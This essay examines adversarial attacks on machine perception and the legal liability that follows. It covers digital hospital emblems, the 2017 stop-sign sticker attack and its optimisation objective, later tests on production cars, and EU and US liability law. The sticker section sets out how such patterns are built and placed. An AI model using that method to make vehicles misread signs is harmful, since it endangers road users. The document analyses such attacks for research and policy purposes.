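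Some eligible hospitals may choose not to use the emblem. SecurityWeek reported early critics' fears that it would point attackers to "soft targets". Gisel answers that people may have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but that the marking turned out to protect them. This suggests armies might respect a digital emblem, but criminals who demand ransoms from anyone they can reach have less reason to do so. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore insist that hospitals must be able to remove the emblem when they think it increases their risk.

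A missing digital emblem may mean that a hospital is being careful, that it cannot afford the system, or that an earlier attack has taken the emblem offline. The hospital is still protected in each case, just as it would be without a painted cross.

Suppose 1,000 servers are identified as medical, but 50 of them are falsely identified. If 800 of the 950 genuine servers have signed emblems and two of the false ones have emblems signed with stolen keys, only about one signed emblem in 400 is false. An army can safely set its software to spare every server with a signed emblem. Of the 198 servers without a valid signature, 150 are genuine, so an army that attacked them all would hit 150 protected servers to stop 48 false ones.

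The danger to each unsigned hospital would grow as more hospitals adopted signed emblems. If 940 of the 950 hospitals had them, 48 of the 58 unsigned servers would be falsely claiming to be hospitals, and a commander might start to treat a missing signature as proof of deception. The ten genuine ones would probably include some of the poorest hospitals. An attack program should therefore spare a server that has a valid signature, but should never count a missing signature as evidence that a server is a target.

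## A stop sign with stickers: who pays under civilian law

A stop sign has no digital signature, so a driverless car has to recognise it largely by sight. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that black and white stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. If a car acted on that mistake and hit a cyclist, whoever placed the stickers would have committed a crime, but the cyclist might still be able to claim compensation from the carmaker.

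### How the stickers worked

The researchers used much the same kind of search as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle. A program looked for the pattern *δ* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*λ* · ‖*M* · *δ*‖ + *N* + E[ *J*(*x* + *T*(*M* · *δ*), "speed limit 45") ]

*x* is a photograph of the sign, and *T* adjusts the pattern to the sign's angle and size in that photograph. *J* measures how far the classifier is from giving the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over many photographs. The mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, because an attacker cannot alter the background. *N* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and *λ* sets the weight given to the pattern's size.

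The researchers chose where to put the patches by first having the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was easiest to mislead, so the researchers put the patches there. They made the patches look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. They also used photographs of real signs, whereas the turtle's designers had relied on simulated views.

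The researchers attacked two classifiers of their own. One recognised 17 common American signs and was 91 per cent accurate in ordinary tests. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, was 95.7 per cent accurate. From 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side, the first classifier always read the stickered stop sign as a 45 speed limit. The second read the sign stickered for it as an 80 limit from 12 of the 15. The researchers then fixed a phone camera to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph. The stickers worked against the first classifier in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames and against the second in 87.5 per cent.

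Eykholt and colleagues knew exactly how both classifiers worked, and they cropped each image around the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers produced the chosen label about 70 per cent of the time with one classifier and 60 per cent with the other. The first classifier's score for "speed limit 45" ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across the 15 positions, so a system with a threshold of 0.80 would have rejected the label every time. That system would still have failed to recognise the stop sign, which is dangerous in a car.

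### Tests on complete systems

A car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on software that does both, though Eykholt's group soon adapted its method to fool one such detector.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the broadest test on real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands and tried to make them miss a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They had no access to the carmakers' software, so they designed the stickers on public AI models, using Eykholt's method and two others. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, the stickers failed in all three runs. In the other two, they succeeded in all three runs. Both successes were against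 the stop sign on the same car, and one used Eykholt's method. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers tried their attacks on unfamiliar academic models.

Three runs per combination are very few, since a sticker that worked 60 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of failing all three. But 84 failures across 28 combinations are good evidence that stickers designed on one model seldom work on another company's car.

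Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that three of the four cars stored signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, these cars kept it for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a stop sign from such a car, stickers must therefore work throughout the approach. If they hid the sign in 84.8 per cent of frames, and frames were independent, they would hide it for 20 frames in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. Successive frames are not independent, so the true figure would be higher. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car that Wang's team fooled had it, and they never fooled the car without it.

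If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attacker who wants it to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one wrong reading. That may help explain the results in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), where altered signs made production cars from two brands display a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" warning in 97 per cent of runs.

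Both teams judged success by what the car displayed, and Wang's team drove at only 5 mph in an empty car park. Neither team showed a car running a stop sign. A crash is plausible, at least for some cars, but the following case is hypothetical. Someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a driverless car fails to stop and breaks a cyclist's leg. The police never find out who put them there.

### What EU law requires of designers

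The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, designers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 15 therefore treats a deceptive sticker as a cybersecurity problem, even when nobody breaks into a computer.

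The article does not specify how often an attack may succeed. The measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares these duties with machine-learning research to help the bodies writing the technical standards. Makers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Unless the standards require a figure for accuracy under attack, buyers may get only the figure for normal conditions.

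Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 15 would not apply to a weapon's classifier, even one that shared most of its design with a car's. If a company sold the same model to an army and to civilian customers, only the civilian use would fall under the Act.

A regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they begin on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Systems already on sale before the date that applies to them are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

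Article 15 will not bind carmakers directly even in 2028, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to cars. Conventus Law's *Impact of the EU's AI Act Proposal on Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* explained that the Act's requirements would reach driverless cars through later rules on vehicle approval. According to the European Commission, lawmakers left cars out of the EU's general law on the security of digital products because carmakers already have to comply with a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. A court may have to decide whether stickers on a road sign count as a cyberattack on the car that reads it.

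### Compensation without fault

The cyclist's best chance of compensation is the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so a car sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules. Courts have not yet interpreted the new rules.

Under the Directive published by the Council of the EU (2024), software is a product and manufacturers are liable without fault, so the cyclist has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and the Directive's preamble confirms that a vulnerability can make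 a product defective. A warning in the manual that stickers may confuse the car would not be enough to make it safe.

Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also helped cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The cyclist can therefore claim the full amount from the carmaker, which may then try to recover money under national law from whoever placed the stickers. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the claim, for instance if an injured owner had negligently failed to install a security update.

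This helps the cyclist only if the car was defective. Human drivers stop at signs with graffiti every day, so the public can reasonably expect a driverless car to do the same. The claim would be weaker if the culprit had removed the sign, because a careful human driver might also have driven through.

The Directive also makes the defect easier to prove. Once the cyclist has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. The cyclist doesn't have to explain how the AI works, but the company can rebut any of these presumptions.

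A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. Researchers published the sticker attack in 2017, so this defence looks weak even if this particular pattern was new, because the defect is the classifier's weakness to such patterns, which has been public for years.

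The defence also covers only defects that nobody could discover, so it does not protect a company that knows its classifier is vulnerable, even if no fix exists. The company must argue instead that the public is not entitled to expect a car that no sticker can fool. This argument has some force, because even the best published technical defences fail against many attacks. It is much weaker if the car could have checked a stored map that showed a stop sign at the junction.

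Manufacturers also remain liable if a car becomes unsafe because they failed to supply a necessary software update that was within their control. Wang and colleagues told the maker of the vulnerable car what they had found. If that company sold cars with the same flaw under the new rules and left it unrepaired, it would find it especially hard to avoid liability.

### When a crime does not excuse the maker in the United States

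American product liability is mostly state law, and the details vary. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, gives the general principle that another person's crime does not free a company from liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that make the company's conduct negligent. For example, a firm that sells a front-door lock which opens at a sharp knock cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. A crime that the firm had no reason to expect usually ends its responsibility.

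A jury could easily find that a carmaker should have expected someone to tamper with a stop sign, since vandals did so long before cars had cameras. But the cyclist must also show that the company was negligent or that the car was defective. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

A poisoning case shows how much a maker's precautions matter. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, and in 1986 a woman in New York State died in the same way. By then the maker could plainly foresee the crime. A federal court still ruled in its favour in 1988, because the maker had put several protective seals on the package and no package could keep out every poisoner. A carmaker could make a similar argument if its car used maps and more than one kind of sensor, but probably not if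 the car relied on a single camera.

Some states also let the jury divide the blame, and each wrongdoer pays only its share. Suppose the cyclist's losses are $2 million and the jury assigns 20 per cent of the blame to the carmaker and 80 per cent to the person who put up the stickers, whom nobody can find. The cyclist would get $400,000 from the carmaker. Under the EU Directive, the carmaker would owe the full $2 million.

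### Whether tricking a car is hacking

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) consider how American law treats both the person who tricks a robot and the company that made it. Three of them had worked on the sticker experiment. In their example, an engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to alter a stop sign so that cars speed up instead of stopping. The company's founder takes its own cars off the road, then defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and someone is hurt.

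They ask whether the founder has violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. One offence under the Act is knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmitted false information to the car. Courts have read the Act broadly when public safety was at stake, and one applied it to a man who jammed a police radio system.

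But the founder didn't bypass a password or any other security measure, and only showed a sign to a camera built to read signs. Calo and colleagues compare this to the case of a gambler who found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court refused to apply the Act because the gambler had not circumvented any security. Calo and colleagues conclude that the law is unclear. The Supreme Court narrowed another part of the Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but that case concerned a police officer who misused a database, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers putting stickers on a sign.

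Calo and colleagues have reservations about reading the Act more broadly. If altering a sign to fool a car is hacking, then wearing make-up to fool a face-recognition camera, which they regard as a reasonable way to protect one's privacy, may be hacking too. Researchers who test cars for weaknesses might also face lawsuits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that does not stop a company from suing. Even without the Act, prosecutors could charge the founder under ordinary laws against tampering with road signs and injuring people.

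The Act imposes no liability for making a vulnerable product. Calo and colleagues therefore look to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency that acts against companies with inadequate security. If the agency considers only break-ins, companies have too little reason to protect their products against tricks. They propose that it treat poor resilience to known adversarial techniques as an unfair practice, so that makers would have a duty even if the person who tricked the product had not legally hacked it. They admit that nobody has settled how much resilience is enough.

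### Who can prevent the crash most cheaply

One argument for making the carmaker pay comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If the law places the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, that party has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 driverless cars, and altered signs cause two crashes a year, each costing €3 million. Checking signs against a map would cost €20 per car, or €2 million a year, and prevent 90% of the harm. Towns could prevent as much by inspecting every sign often enough, but that would cost €15 million. If the company has to pay for the crashes, it will buy the map checks and cut its yearly cost from €6 million to €2.6 million. If only the people who altered the signs are liable, and nobody can find them, the company saves €2 million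 a year by not buying the checks.

Taken literally, the argument would make the person who put the stickers on the sign pay, because they could have prevented the crash without spending anything by leaving the sign alone. It favours making the carmaker pay only because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people who expect never to be caught or have no money to lose.

This argument is a good way to decide who should pay the cyclist first, but not who deserves punishment. Critics can object that it lets the wrongdoer off, because the court asks who could have bought a better map instead of who did something wicked, and the public may come to see a crime as a product fault. The objection would be serious if the carmaker's payment cancelled the culprit's guilt, but it does not do so under EU or American law. Prosecutors can still charge the culprit, and the carmaker has a financial reason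 to help find them.

The complaint that the law may require defences that do not exist is harder to answer. If no precaution would have worked at a reasonable price, making the company pay prevents no crashes and only spreads the loss, in this example by adding €60 a year to the cost of running each car. That may still be fairer than leaving the cyclist to pay, but it is an argument for insurance rather than prevention. Liability could also make the cars worse if a company hardened its classifier to impress a court and the classifier then misread more ordinary signs.

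However, a carmaker can do more than improve the classifier. It can also design the car to check a map, use a second sensor or slow down at junctions. A court should look at the whole car before it accepts that the carmaker could have done nothing.

The two legal systems differ most over the harm that remains after every worthwhile precaution. In the example, map checks still leave €0.6 million of harm a year. Under a negligence rule, the carmaker has done enough, so the victims bear that loss unless someone finds the culprits. Under the EU Directive, the carmaker bears it if the court considers the car defective.

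### Victims of a deceived weapon

Suppose a stranger handed out figurines in a French shopping centre, and a security robot classified them as rifles and injured people. The victims could claim compensation from the robot's maker under the Directive without proving that the company was at fault. The villagers in the story of the sentry guns and the turtle figurines would have no such claim under the law of armed conflict. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires the warring party to pay compensation, but only if it has violated the rules. If the army that deployed the guns had taken every feasible precaution, it would owe the villagers nothing under that article. The deceiver's side would owe compensation, but victims generally depend on their own government to pursue such claims.

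Victims' chances are not much better in national courts. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whom nobody had deceived, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it targets in combat, and that letting them sue the manufacturers would undermine this rule. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability, while the manufacturers paid nothing.

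The Product Liability Directive, unlike the AI Act, has no general exclusion for military products in its article on scope, so someone injured by a defective weapon inside the EU might try to claim under it. A civilian injured in a war zone outside the EU would first have to persuade a court that European law governed the claim, and the manufacturer could argue that the army had specified the design.

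A weapon maker therefore has less to fear from victims than a carmaker does, so the pressure to make weapons resist deception has to come mainly from the army that buys them. The army can refuse a system that fails its legal review. Or, though the villagers have no say in the contract, the army can use it to require the supplier to fix weaknesses and share the cost of any compensation.
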